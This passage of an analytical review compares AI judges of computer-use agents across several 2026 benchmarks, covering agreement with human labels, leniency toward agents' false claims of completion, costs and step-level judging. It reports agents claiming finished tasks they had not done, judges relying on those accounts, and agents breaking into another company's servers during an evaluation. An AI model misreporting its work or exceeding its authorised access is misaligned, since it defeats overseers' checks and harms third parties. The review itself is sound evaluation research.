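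But people can also defer to a detailed, confident explanation. The study had no control in which annotators read an equally detailed argument for the wrong verdict, so it can't separate corrected mistakes from deference. The true kappa for this set is probably between the two figures.

### What it means to match human agreement

Rosset and colleagues conclude that their judge, the Universal Verifier, agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. The annotators' kappa with one another was 0.57 before they saw the verdicts and 0.53 afterwards. The Universal Verifier's kappa of 0.58 with the annotators is slightly above both figures, but its kappa with the labels they gave before seeing the verdicts is 0.39, well below both.

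Two annotators agreed on 79.6% of runs before they saw the verdicts. If they were equally accurate and made independent errors, each was right about 88% of the time, so even a judge that truly matched one of them would get about one run in eight wrong.

The comparison also favours the judge. The researchers compared individual annotators with each other, but compared the judge with a label that a third person settled whenever the first two disagreed. Under the same assumptions, the settled label would be right about 96% of the time. A judge as good as one annotator should then agree with it on about 86% of runs. The Universal Verifier agreed with 79% of the first labels and about 90% of the revised ones.

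The two annotators in AgentRewardBench did better, agreeing on 89.3% of runs, which corresponds to a kappa of nearly 0.8 if they called similar shares of runs successful. They were specialists in web agents and could open the websites themselves when the screenshots were unclear. The low agreement on CUAVerifierBench may therefore reflect how people reviewed those runs more than any limit on what a careful reviewer can determine.

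### Does the design matter more than the model?

The most important result for forecasting is that a newer model did not consistently improve the older judges. With GPT-5.2, WebJudge's kappa fell from 0.44 to 0.33 on the first set and rose only from 0.26 to 0.31 on the second. WebVoyager's judge improved but stayed far behind the Universal Verifier. Rosset and colleagues conclude that their judge's advantage comes from its design. If they are right, forecasters can't predict how good judges will be just by extrapolating model quality.

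The new model changed the results partly by making the judges stricter. In all four comparisons, failure recall rose and success recall fell. d′, which measures how well a judge distinguishes successes from failures separately from how strict it is, improved substantially for one of the two older judges. For WebVoyager's judge, it rose from about 0.8 to 1.4 on the first set and from 0.9 to 1.5 on the second. For WebJudge, it went from 1.2 to 1.3 and from 1.4 to 1.2, which is no clear change on samples this small.

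The researchers also ran the Universal Verifier itself with different models on the first set:

| Model in the Universal Verifier | Kappa on outcomes |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 0.59 |
| o3 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.70 |

With GPT-4o as the model, replacing WebVoyager's judge with the Universal Verifier raises kappa from 0.31 to 0.53. Then replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 raises it to 0.72. The two gains are about the same size, so this comparison doesn't support crediting the judge's design alone for the improvement. Scores level off from o3 onwards. Later models may have stopped helping, but errors in the labels could also cause the plateau. The differences among the later models are too small to interpret, since repeated runs with identical prompts gave kappas from 0.64 to 0.71.

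The choice of runs also favoured the Universal Verifier. The researchers developed it on these 140 runs over 32 experiments, and its prompts contain the guidelines they gave the in-house annotators, such as which small flaws to forgive. The older judges kept their original prompts, so they may have lost points for applying different rules rather than for misreading the runs. A fairer test would give all three judges the same guidelines. The second set is a cleaner comparison because outsiders labelled it, and the Universal Verifier still has a large lead there over WebVoyager's judge with the same model, at 0.58 to 0.36.

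Other experiments support a more moderate version of the claim. Xue and colleagues found that replacing WebVoyager's judge with WebJudge raised agreement with people by 9.7 points with GPT-4o and 7.0 points with o4-mini. Replacing GPT-4o with o4-mini raised it by 4.8 points for WebVoyager's judge and 2.1 points for WebJudge. The judge's design again mattered more than the model, but the two models were released within about a year of each other.

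Wan and colleagues tested one reason why a judge's design might matter. They always gave the judge the screenshot that decided the case, then added other screenshots from the same run. The judge's F1 score fell as they added more. The same quantity of meaningless images did not cause this drop, so the judge was distracted by similar images, not just affected by the longer input. A design that shows the model fewer screenshots at a time works around this weakness, but its advantage could shrink if future models no longer have it.

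Sun and colleagues tested 27 judges on the same computer-use runs for *OSReward* and found that stronger models judge better, so a forecast has to allow for progress in both models and judge designs.

### Judging a stronger agent

Rosset and colleagues also compared the Universal Verifier with the judges that three benchmarks normally use. They had no human labels for this, so they treated the Universal Verifier's verdicts as correct. The table gives the share of runs rejected by the Universal Verifier that each benchmark's own judge accepted.

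| Benchmark | Agent: Fara-7B | Agent: GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 60% | 72% |
| Online-Mind2Web (the tasks from Xue and colleagues) | 23% | 49% |
| WebTailBench | 25% | 49% |

The benchmarks' judges seem to mark far more failures as successes when the agent is GPT-5, as one would expect if a stronger agent's failures look more like successes.

But the Universal Verifier's strictness could produce much of the same pattern. Suppose it rejects 30% of real successes whichever agent it judges, and never accepts a failure. On Online-Mind2Web, it accepted 15.8% of Fara-7B's runs and 48.6% of GPT-5's. About 8% of the Fara-7B runs it rejected would then be real successes, compared with about 40% of the GPT-5 runs it rejected. A benchmark judge that correctly accepted those successes would appear to make far more errors on GPT-5 than on Fara-7B.

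The 30% figure can't hold on every benchmark, because on WebVoyager it would put GPT-5's true success rate above 100%. But without human labels for GPT-5's runs, the table is only weak evidence that stronger agents are harder to judge.

### Disputed successes

The labels in AgentRewardBench are also open to dispute. An expert working with Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 runs that the benchmark's annotators had marked as successful and rejected 8 (27%). In one of these runs, the task was to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot. The agent chose an item with a phone screenshot, and the original annotator accepted it.

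The sample was only 30 runs, so the true share could be anywhere from about 14% to 44%. Some of the disputes may also come from different rules rather than mistakes. The AgentRewardBench annotators recorded side effects separately from success, while Rosset and colleagues count a run with a serious side effect as a failure. Either way, if 27% of the benchmark's successes are failures under the stricter rules, a judge that applied those rules perfectly would have a success recall of only about 73%. WebJudge's low recall could therefore partly reflect better judgement.

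*Same Executions, Different Gaps* (2026) shows that the judging rule alone can change the measured gap between two agents. It took 300 AgentRewardBench tasks that both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-VL had attempted, and had the same judges evaluate the runs under two rules, prediction and certification. When a judge called Astra was given the narrower of two views of each run, Claude's success rate was 8.3 points higher than Qwen's under prediction but only 1.3 points higher under certification. The original annotators had put the gap at about 11 points. Changing the rule had a smaller effect when Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 judged the same view, and those effects could have been due to chance.

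### Can an AI system design the judge?

If design matters this much, progress depends partly on how quickly good designs can be found. Rosset and colleagues tested whether an AI system could find them. The human expert had spent three weeks on 32 experiments and reached a kappa of about 0.7. The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same code and the general design principles, but replaced the expert's 2,000 lines of prompts with blanks. It had to raise kappa without raising the false positive rate, and a second agent checked that it wasn't copying test examples into the prompts.

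The system took about a day, and its kappa levelled off at around 0.55. Rosset and colleagues describe this as 70% of the expert's quality in 5% of the time. The system mostly adjusted thresholds and reworded rules to fix individual errors. The expert had made larger changes after noticing a general pattern. For example, when the judge kept failing runs over trivial points, the expert told it to separate minor flaws from critical failures.

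The system did better when it started from the expert's finished prompts, reaching a higher kappa than the expert's best. Its most useful change was to pass the rubric score to the step that decides the outcome. If the agent had earned at least 95% of the points, the judge now had to name a specific critical problem before failing the run.

Chance may explain some of that improvement. The system tested its changes on the same 140 runs that the expert had used, and the scores varied from one attempt to the next. It discarded one set of changes because kappa had fallen, then restored them after it measured the existing version again and found that an earlier high score had been lucky.

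## OSReward: 27 judges on the same computer-use runs

*OSReward* (Sun et al., July 2026) tested 27 vision-language models as judges of the same 1,019 runs of agents using computers and phones. All the models used the same judge design and prompt, so the differences in their scores come from the models. The Universal Verifier experiments varied both the judge's design and the model inside it.

### Building the test set

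Annotators explored the applications and wrote about 1,500 instructions, and other annotators rejected almost half as ambiguous or impossible. Agents running on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models attempted the rest on the web, on an emulated Android phone, and on Windows and Ubuntu desktops. Some runs took about a dozen steps, and the longest took 100. An automatic filter removed runs ruined by anti-bot checks or crashes, so that the remaining failures would come from the agents.

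Three annotators read each of the remaining 1,128 runs in full and wrote down the reasons for their verdicts. All three agreed on 75% of the runs. Two senior reviewers discussed each of the other 282 and settled its label. The team then discarded 109 runs that still had quality problems, which left 440 successes and 579 failures. The labelling took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes per run kept.

A subset called OSReward-Hard contains 284 of the runs, mostly ones the annotators had disagreed on. Senior reviewers rechecked the candidates and corrected 18 labels. About 70% of the hard runs are failures, because the researchers wanted to test how easily false successes fool judges. In one false success, the agent had to run "git status" in a terminal. Its account reads as though it did, but the command never appears on the screen. In another, the agent entered a plausible spreadsheet formula and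 saved the file, but the formula returned zero even though the source data were not zero.

The annotators disagreed on 282 runs, so at least 91 of the 373 candidates for the hard subset must have been runs they agreed on. If the researchers picked some of those because judges got them wrong, that selection accounts for part of the drop in scores on this subset.

### Scores on the full set and the hard subset

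Each judge received the last five screenshots and the full text of the agent's actions and reasoning. The table gives the results for ten of the 27 judges and for a hypothetical judge that always answers "fail".

| Judge | Full set: accuracy | Success / failure recall | Hard subset: accuracy | Success / failure recall | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91.1% / 88.9% | 69.7% | 69.8% / 69.7% | 69.7% |
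| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 91.8% / 87.8% | 67.3% | 66.3% / 67.7% | 67.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.5% | 92.7% / 87.7% | 67.3% | 72.1% / 65.2% | 68.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 97.5% / 80.3% | 59.2% | 90.7% / 45.5% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 87.3% / 87.0% | 63.0% | 62.8% / 63.1% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.0% | 96.6% / 79.8% | 57.0% | 86.0% / 44.4% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 85.8% | 95.2% / 78.6% | 58.5% | 91.9% / 43.9% | 67.9% |
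| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 73.0% / 92.2% | 63.0% | 30.2% / 77.3% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 96.8% / 69.0% | 39.4% | 90.7% / 17.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 99.8% / 46.3% | 31.1% | 98.8% / 1.5% | 50.2% |
| Always "fail" | 56.8% | 0% / 100% | 69.7% | 0% / 100% | 50.0% |

Sun and colleagues don't derive the 90% accuracy threshold for training rewards, so it is best treated as a convention. None of the 27 judges reached it under the standard settings, though the top three came within half a point. With 1,019 runs, chance could shift these scores by about two points either way, so it is unclear whether the true accuracy of those three is above or below 90%.

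Claude Opus 4.8's recalls on the full set give a d′ of about 2.57, just above the 2.56 needed for both recalls to reach 90%. However, the longest of these runs stop at 100 steps, where the range covered by the forecasting question begins.

On the hard subset, the best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, has the same accuracy as one that ignores the runs. The published recalls imply that the subset contains 86 successes and 198 failures, so a judge that always answers "fail" is right on 198 of 284 runs, or 69.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 also got 198 runs right (60 successes and 138 failures). It clearly distinguished successes from failures to some extent, but this shows up only in balanced accuracy, where it scores 69.7% and the constant judge scores 50%.

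Accuracy also misleads further down the table. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 tie at 63.0% on the hard subset, but GPT-5.2 reached that score by rejecting most of both the successes and the failures, and its balanced accuracy is nine points lower than GPT-5.4's. The open-weight Qwen3.5-397B has lower accuracy than both but higher balanced accuracy. With only 86 successes in the subset, balanced accuracy has a margin of error of about six points, so these results don't clearly separate the top few judges.

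### Most runs no longer separate the judges

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-4o, a much older model, were each right on about 97% of the 735 runs outside the hard subset. On the full set, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 89.7% and GPT-4o scored 81.0%, and almost all of that gap comes from the hard runs. Some small open models were less accurate even on the 735 other runs. Qwen3-VL-30B, for example, got about 84% of them right.

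Claude Opus 4.8 scores no better than GPT-4o on the 735 easier runs, but on the hard runs it scores 30 points higher in accuracy and 16 points higher in balanced accuracy. The slope of any trend in judges' scores therefore depends heavily on the share of hard runs in the test, which the benchmark's designers choose.

### Leniency bias

On the full set, 23 of the 27 judges showed leniency bias. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one across all the judges, and by about two to one among the strongest. Across all the judges, two-thirds of errors were acceptances of a task that the agent had left incomplete.

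Sun and colleagues write that every judge's most common error is accepting an incomplete task. That can't be right for GPT-5.2, whose recalls imply that it wrongly accepted about 45 runs and wrongly rejected about 119. Leniency is common among these models, but a model can also be much too strict.

The bias is much larger on the hard subset, where GPT-4o caught 17% of the failures and Qwen3-VL-30B caught 3 of 198. Judges did worst on Windows runs and best on mobile ones. They were also worse at catching agents that had misread the screen than agents that had planned badly. A bad plan is usually visible in the agent's written reasoning, but a misread number looks no different from a correct one. In one run on Yahoo Finance, the agent reached the right page for Nvidia's shares, then misread both a figure and the period it covered.

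Some of the accuracy gap between judges on this subset comes from leniency more than skill. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is 10 points less accurate than Claude Opus 4.8 there, but its d′ is slightly higher (about 1.2 compared with 1.0). If the bell-curve model holds, a stricter Sonnet would do at least as well as Opus. Sun and colleagues suggest that prompting the judge to check explicitly for completion might reduce the leniency, but they did not test this.

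### Do judges follow the agent's account?

To find out what the verdicts depend on, the researchers removed or changed one part of the input at a time.

| Change | Average effect on accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's actions and reasoning | −7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Remove the reasoning, keep the actions | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
| Use different screenshots, or remove the red click marker | Less than half a point | 5–7% |
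| Change nothing, but sample the judge's answer again | Little change | 6–9% |

Varying the number of final screenshots from one to sixteen changed each judge's accuracy by two or three points, with no trend. The changes to the screenshots thus altered no more verdicts than random variation in the judge's answers did. Removing the text altered about three times as many verdicts, and accuracy fell several times more on web tasks, where the text often contains typed words that the last few screenshots don't show.

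Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely more on the agent's account than on the screen. This would explain the leniency bias, because in a false success the agent claims to have completed the task.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment supports only part of it. The text includes a log of what the agent did as well as its claims, and a careful judge should use that log. Removing only the reasoning made judges slightly less accurate, so the agent's commentary helped them on average. It could still mislead them on false successes, which wouldn't be visible in the overall averages. The cleanest test would be to remove the reasoning from those runs alone and see whether judges reject more of them.

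### Five screenshots or all of them

These results seem to contradict Rosset and colleagues, who argue that a judge must search every screenshot because a decisive change can appear briefly anywhere in a run. They argue that a judge that looks at only a fixed selection of them will miss more of these changes as runs get longer.

Both can be right, because the two teams changed different things. Sun and colleagues mostly added more screenshots from the end of the run. In a 100-step run, going from the last five screenshots to the last sixteen still leaves out more than 80, possibly including the decisive one. The Universal Verifier can select that screenshot wherever it occurs. Wan and colleagues found that extra screenshots can also distract a judge, so the benefit and the distraction may roughly cancel out when a judge receives more of them in a single request.

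Average accuracy can also hide poor performance on long runs. If the final screen is enough to judge most runs, better evidence about the others will barely change the overall score. Sun and colleagues found signs of this when they tested eight judges on runs from OSWorld, an older benchmark of desktop tasks. Past 16 steps, accuracy fell from 76% to 57%, and the share of failed runs that judges accepted rose from 20% to 37%. They attribute this to the limit of five screenshots. Longer tasks are probably harder to judge for other reasons too, and the correct answers came from OSWorld's checking programs, which sometimes make mistakes. Even so, a judge that does well with five screenshots on a mixed set of runs could do badly on runs of a hundred steps or more.

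### Long recordings with no agent narrative

*AgentHorizon*, published by Lù and colleagues in October 2026, provides evidence on both questions. Its runs are screen recordings of people, so they contain no agent's reasoning or closing message. The median recording has 121 steps. Contributors wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. A recording is a success when paired with its own instruction and becomes a failure that looks like careful, finished work when paired with the other. In one 115-step failure, a logo has a pentagon instead of the required triangle, and every later step goes smoothly.

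The harder part of the benchmark has 528 items that three open models often got wrong. The judges either received the whole recording, with up to 300 screenshots, in one request or used tools to open individual screenshots.

| Judge | One request: success / failure recall | Balanced accuracy | With tools: success / failure recall | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.4% / 80.7% | 68.6% | 71.8% / 90.0% | 80.9% |
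| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.0% / 84.7% | 77.4% | 65.6% / 89.7% | 77.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 93.8% / 61.5% | 77.6% | 75.3% / 65.4% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 85.9% / 47.2% | 66.5% | 67.4% / 71.1% | 69.2% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were too strict here, though both were slightly too lenient on the full set of *OSReward*. That fits the idea that an agent's confident account makes strong judges lenient, although the two benchmarks also contain different kinds of failure. The smaller models were lenient even without an account, at least when they received everything at once. Qwen 3.6 27B called 98.9% of the recordings successful when it saw them without any instruction, so it may judge a recording successful just because it looks coherent and finished.

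GPT-5.5 gained 12 points when it could choose its screenshots, as Rosset and colleagues would expect, but Qwen 3.6 27B lost 7. Lù and colleagues point out that the tools came with other changes, such as how the system managed its memory of earlier steps, so better screenshot choices may not explain the whole gain. They also warn that the recordings contain only near misses, without the loops, crashes and gradual drift common in agents' runs.

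Even with tools, the best judge rejected more than a quarter of the successful recordings. On the 683 items in the easier part of the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a balanced accuracy of 94.6% and GPT-5.5 reached 92.6%.

### More thinking, more samples and more judges

Sun and colleagues also tried to improve the same models' verdicts by letting them reason for longer before answering. This added 2.8 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the weakest judges, but only 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 gained more than that pattern would suggest, rising from 89.0% at medium effort to 90.4% at the highest setting. The gain is 14 runs out of 1,019, which could be luck, but it takes GPT-5.5 over the 90% bar. Claude Opus 4.6 also reached 90.0% at its highest setting. Whether any judge had met the bar by mid-2026 therefore depends on how much reasoning the tester allowed.

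Sampling a judge's answer repeatedly left its average accuracy about the same, though 6% to 9% of the individual verdicts changed. These changes mostly cancel out when measuring an agent's overall success rate, but in reinforcement learning, every wrong verdict gives the agent a misleading signal.

A majority vote of the top three judges beat the best single judge by only about one point, because the judges tend to fail on the same runs. If three judges were each right 90% of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority vote would be right 97% of the time.

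Cohen's kappa between pairs of top judges was about 0.71, which Sun and colleagues take as evidence of these shared mistakes. This is fairly weak evidence on its own, because two 90%-accurate judges with independent errors would already have a kappa of about 0.64 on these runs. Mixing judges from different companies isn't a remedy, since the average kappa across all 27 models was 0.73 between models from the same family and 0.71 between models from different ones.

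On 99% of runs, at least one judge in the pool gave the right verdict. A pool that contains very lenient and very strict judges will nearly always include a right answer. For example, one judge that always said "success" and another that always said "fail" would together cover 100% of runs. The 99% figure is therefore weak evidence of the untapped potential that Sun and colleagues see in choosing the right judge for each run.

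### Grading how well a run went

Annotators also graded the 440 successful runs on efficiency and alignment. Efficiency measures how direct the path was, and alignment measures whether the agent did anything outside the user's intent, such as accidentally clicking on an advertisement or briefly archiving an email. Only 59 runs lost marks for alignment, so a judge that gave every run full marks would be right 87% of the time. OSReward therefore averages the recall for each grade, which gives that judge 50%.

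On this measure, GPT-5.5 scored highest for alignment, at 58.7%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest for efficiency, at 71.4%. GPT-5.5 had the highest average across the two scales, at 63.5%. Judges gave most runs top marks for alignment almost regardless of what the agent had done.

OSReward also measured how often a judge gave the better of two runs the higher grade, counting ties as half. GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 65.6%, a few points above their averages for the grades themselves. Some of the weakness therefore comes from where judges set the cutoffs between grades, and adjusting those cutoffs might recover a little of it. Most of it would remain, because a judge that scores only about two-thirds on this measure often can't tell the better run from the worse one.

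### OS-Shepherd

Strong judges were too expensive for large training runs, so Sun and colleagues trained two cheaper ones, OS-Shepherd-9B and OS-Shepherd-35B. They had existing judges give about 320,000 verdicts on agent runs. They kept a run only if nearly all its verdicts agreed and none of the strongest judges dissented, which left about 70,000 runs. They then trained the new models to imitate the judges' reasoning and verdicts on those runs.

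A second stage used reinforcement learning on about 3,000 runs, mostly false successes that the model misjudged in its most likely answer but sometimes judged correctly when sampled repeatedly. The reward was 1 for a correct verdict, 0.1 for a wrong verdict in the right format, and 0 for an answer in the wrong format.

The table compares the models before and after training.

| Model | Full set: balanced accuracy | Hard subset: success / failure recall | Hard subset: balanced accuracy |
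|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 79.4% | 97.7% / 14.1% | 55.9% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.3% | 66.3% / 57.6% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, before training | 83.5% | 83.7% / 36.9% | 60.3% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 85.6% | 68.6% / 60.1% | 64.3% |

Training raised the smaller model's failure recall on the hard subset from 14.1% to 57.6%. It caught about 86 more of the 198 failures, but also wrongly rejected about 27 more of the 86 successes. Most of the change therefore came from the model becoming stricter, and balanced accuracy rose by only six points. Its d′ did not improve (about 0.9 before and 0.6 after), though the first figure is unreliable because the untrained model had rejected only two successes. Sun and colleagues similarly report that the reinforcement learning stage changed where the model made mistakes but not how many it made.

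The 35-billion-parameter model scored only 2.4 points higher than the 9-billion-parameter model on the hard subset and slightly lower on the full set. This is weaker evidence against the benefits of scale than it looks, because the larger model activates only about 3 billion parameters for each token and so does less computation per token than the smaller one.

The training data may also limit both models. Judges make many of the same mistakes, so when they all accept a false success, the filter keeps it and the new model learns to treat it as a success. The labels were evidently good enough to improve scores against human verdicts, but the models may still inherit the strong judges' shared errors. OS-Copilot warns on the page for *OS-Shepherd-35B-A3B* that the model may still miss fine visual errors, especially on hard cases.

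### What a verdict costs

At prices from around May 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 cost $86 to $100 to judge the full set once, or 8 to 10 cents per run. GPT-5.5 cost $45, Qwen3.5-397B $8, Gemini 3 Flash $2.02 and OS-Shepherd-9B $1.36.

Sun and colleagues estimate the cost of judging a modest round of reinforcement learning. With 200 updates, 16 tasks per update and 16 attempts per task, the judge must give 51,200 verdicts. These would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8, $2,300 with GPT-5.5 and $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B. A million verdicts would cost roughly $84,000, $45,000 and $1,300 respectively.

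OSReward concludes that reliable judging is unaffordable at this scale, and that OS-Shepherd-9B leads every judge of similar price on the hard subset. Both conclusions depend on measuring judges by accuracy, which favours strict judges on a set that is 70% failures. On that subset, Gemini 3 Flash has a balanced accuracy of 65.2%, compared with 61.9% for OS-Shepherd-9B. It is 4.5 points behind Claude Opus 4.8, which costs more than forty times as much. OS-Shepherd-9B catches 57.6% of the hard failures, compared with 44.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, so it could still be the better choice where accepting a failed run does much more damage than rejecting a successful one.

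### Judges that look for missing evidence

No OSReward scores seem to have appeared for models released after the spring of 2026, so newer judges may already do better than those tested. Researchers have instead worked on giving judges more evidence. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a project led by *OSReward*'s first author, presents a judge that first inspects the recording or the machine, then lists the task's requirements and looks for evidence on each. The judge can use the agent's own claims to decide where to look, but never as proof. It can also decline to give a verdict.

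In tests on live machines, the judge could open files and databases after the agent had finished. It was compared with an ordinary judge, and both used Gemini 3 Flash. On OSWorld, the ordinary judge accepted 27.9% of failed runs and the new one accepted 13.9%, while success recall fell from 75.0% to 71.3%. d′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.6, so the new judge was better at telling successes from failures, not just stricter. On a set of Android tasks, d′ rose from about 1.5 to 2.6. These figures count a declined verdict as a "fail". On the 78% of OSWorld runs where the new judge gave a verdict, it was right 88.7% of the time. When it had only recordings, including those from *OSReward*, it also outperformed other methods, with the largest gains on hard cases.

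A separate project also called *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small judge to decide which checks to request and when to stop. A second model carries out the checks on the live machine. In one task, every slide in a presentation needed notes. GPT-5.4, given only a prompt, requested a comparison of every slide and never reached a verdict. The trained judge requested a search for one slide without notes, which was enough to fail the run. The training reward was highest for correct verdicts reached without a check, and the penalty for a wrong verdict was larger if the judge had not checked.

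Without this training, judges ranging from a 4-billion-parameter model to GPT-5.4 agreed with the benchmarks' checking programs on 68% to 70% of runs, averaged over three benchmarks. The trained 4-billion-parameter judge reached 74%. Wang and colleagues conclude that checking strategy matters more than model size. But the results varied widely by benchmark. Before training, the small model was 8 points behind GPT-5.4 on OSWorld and 9.5 points ahead on a set of phone tasks. On OSWorld, which supplied all of the training and 414 of the 614 test runs, the trained judge roughly matched GPT-5.4, at 82.0% to 81.9%. Its lead in the average comes almost entirely from the other two benchmarks, which had 100 runs each.

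## Judging the steps of a run

A correct verdict on the outcome can leave out most of what someone overseeing an agent wants to know. In one run from *OSWorld-Pro*, a computer-use benchmark from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 completed every sub-goal but at one point spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to the task. An agent can also do harm along the way. During an evaluation in 2026, OpenAI agents broke into another company's servers, and checking only their final answers would not have revealed it. Conversely, an agent can work well and still fail if a sub-goal requires a menu option that doesn't exist.

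The Universal Verifier's process score and OSReward's efficiency and alignment grades each describe a whole run. Several other studies from 2026 tested judges on parts of a run.

### Four questions about every step

*OSWorld-Pro* contains 305 runs, which average 55 steps, and the longest has 149. Each task has about nine sub-goals that the agent must complete in order, such as creating a spreadsheet, adding totals and then inserting a chart. Annotators answered the four questions in the table below for every step. The labelling took more than 5,000 hours. A reviewer also labelled each run before seeing the annotator's answers, which gives a measure of human agreement.

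The judges were GPT-5.6 models in three sizes. Sol is the largest and Luna the smallest. The scores are macro F1, here the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers.

| Question about each step | People | Sol, maximum reasoning | Sol, no reasoning | Luna, maximum reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which sub-goal does it serve? | 98.4 | 97.0 | 94.5 | 97.7 |
| Is that sub-goal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 | 67.5 | 58.9 |
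| Does the step advance it? | 94.1 | 74.7 | 69.5 | 52.8 |
| Does the step complete it? | 97.6 | 94.3 | 67.8 | 93.3 |

The best judge comes close to people at identifying the sub-goal and at recognising when it is complete, but both tests are easier than they sound. The prompt required each step to serve either the same sub-goal as the previous step or the next one in the list, so the judge mainly had to find the points where the agent moved to the next sub-goal. The prompt also required at least one sub-goal for every step where possible, which discourages a judge from reporting steps that serve none, though these may be the most important steps for oversight. The completion score counts only steps where the judge answered the other three questions correctly, so it leaves out many of the hardest ones.

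Judging feasibility is the weakest skill. A judge that called every sub-goal feasible would score about 46, only 16 points below Sol's 61.9. People marked 15.3% of steps as infeasible and Sol marked 5.1%. That rate and Sol's F1 score imply that it found only about a fifth of the infeasible steps. Without reasoning, it found about a third. More reasoning made the judge better at recognising finished work but also more likely to call infeasible steps feasible.

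*OSWorld-Pro* suggests that feasibility and progress are partly subjective. An option can seem missing until the agent opens the right sub-menu, and a code change can add both a feature and a bug. But two people facing the same ambiguities still scored above 90 on both questions. Another likely cause of the gap between the judge and people is that the annotators had detailed rules, such as one saying that rechecking a finished sub-goal is not progress, while the judge's published prompt contains no such rule. Giving the judge the same guidelines might close part of the gap without a better model.

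The scores cover only one model family because the judge receives the whole run in a single request, which can reach 500 megabytes, and Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors. Within the family, the average score over the four questions rose from 75.7 for Luna to 80.9 for the middle size and 82.0 for Sol, so the gains from size were shrinking.

### From step labels to verdicts on runs

The same labels look much better after aggregation. *OSWorld-Pro* counts a sub-goal as completed if the judge marks it complete on at least one step, then compares that status with the human one. The average over tasks is 100 minus the average absolute gap between the judge's and the human percentage of sub-goals completed in each run. The last row of the table below is calculated from the sub-goal scores, assuming nine independent sub-goals per run.

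| Level | People | Sol, maximum reasoning | Sol, no reasoning | Luna, maximum reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps (average of the four scores) | 95.4 | 82.0 | 74.8 | 75.7 |
| Sub-goals | 95.6 | 94.1 | 83.8 | 91.2 |
| Average over tasks | 96.0 | 93.0 | 86.5 | 89.6 |
| Runs with every sub-goal right | 67% | 58% | 20% | 44% |

Sol trails people by 13 points on steps but by less than two on sub-goals. Most of the improvement comes from leaving out the progress labels, which Sol does poorly on and which don't affect a sub-goal's final status. Timing errors also disappear, because a judge that marks completion three steps late gets several step labels wrong but still gets the sub-goal right. Errors can also cancel in the average over tasks. If the judge misses one completed sub-goal and wrongly credits another in the same run, the completion percentage is still correct.

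Requiring a judge to get every sub-goal right has the opposite effect. Sol without reasoning and Luna with maximum reasoning score within a point of each other on steps, but Luna would judge more than twice as many whole runs correctly.

The independence assumption probably makes the last row too pessimistic. If Sol wrongly failed 5.9% of completed sub-goals at random, it would pass only about 58% of even a perfect agent's runs, but it passed 77.7% of Claude Opus 4.8's. Sol's mistakes on those runs must either cluster in the same runs or be mostly wrong acceptances.

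*OSWorld-Pro* justifies using Sol as the judge by its 94.1% agreement with humans on sub-goals. But the paper's headline score is the share of runs with every feasible sub-goal completed, and it reports no human comparison for whole runs. Scoring whole runs instead of sub-goals can also reverse a ranking. By Sol's own verdicts, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 93.1% of feasible sub-goals and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 86.7%. On whole runs, Claude Opus 4.8 led by 77.7% to 74.8% because its failures were concentrated in fewer runs.

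### Finding the step that went wrong

Whether a step makes progress towards a sub-goal is a separate question from whether it does harm. For CUAStepBench, Wan and colleagues collected 278 runs across 177 applications. Human annotators gave each run a verdict and marked each of the 5,634 steps as correct or wrong. The team kept runs that an early version of their judge was unsure about, so the set is deliberately hard.

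The judge SeekJudge divides its work into four roles. The first compares the screenshots before and after each action and writes down what changed. The second identifies what the agent clicked. The third reads the resulting text timeline and chooses a screenshot and a question about it. The fourth answers that question from that screenshot alone. After at most eight rounds of questions, SeekJudge scores the run and puts each step into one of nine classes. Three of these classes count as errors: a wrong action with lasting effects, a pointless repetition and a false claim of completion.

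| Judge | Precision on wrong steps | Recall on wrong steps | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 48.7% | 43.0% | 45.7 |
| SeekJudge-9B | 44.5% | 33.1% | 38.0 |
| CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini | 49.5% | 30.6% | 37.9 |
| CUAJudge with Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.7% | 12.6% | 21.2 |

Only about 500 steps, or 9%, were wrong. The best judge found about 215 of them and also flagged about 225 correct steps. Its precision was therefore about 49%, compared with about 9% for flagging steps at random. Yet the best judge's accuracy was about 91%, the same as for a judge that flagged nothing.

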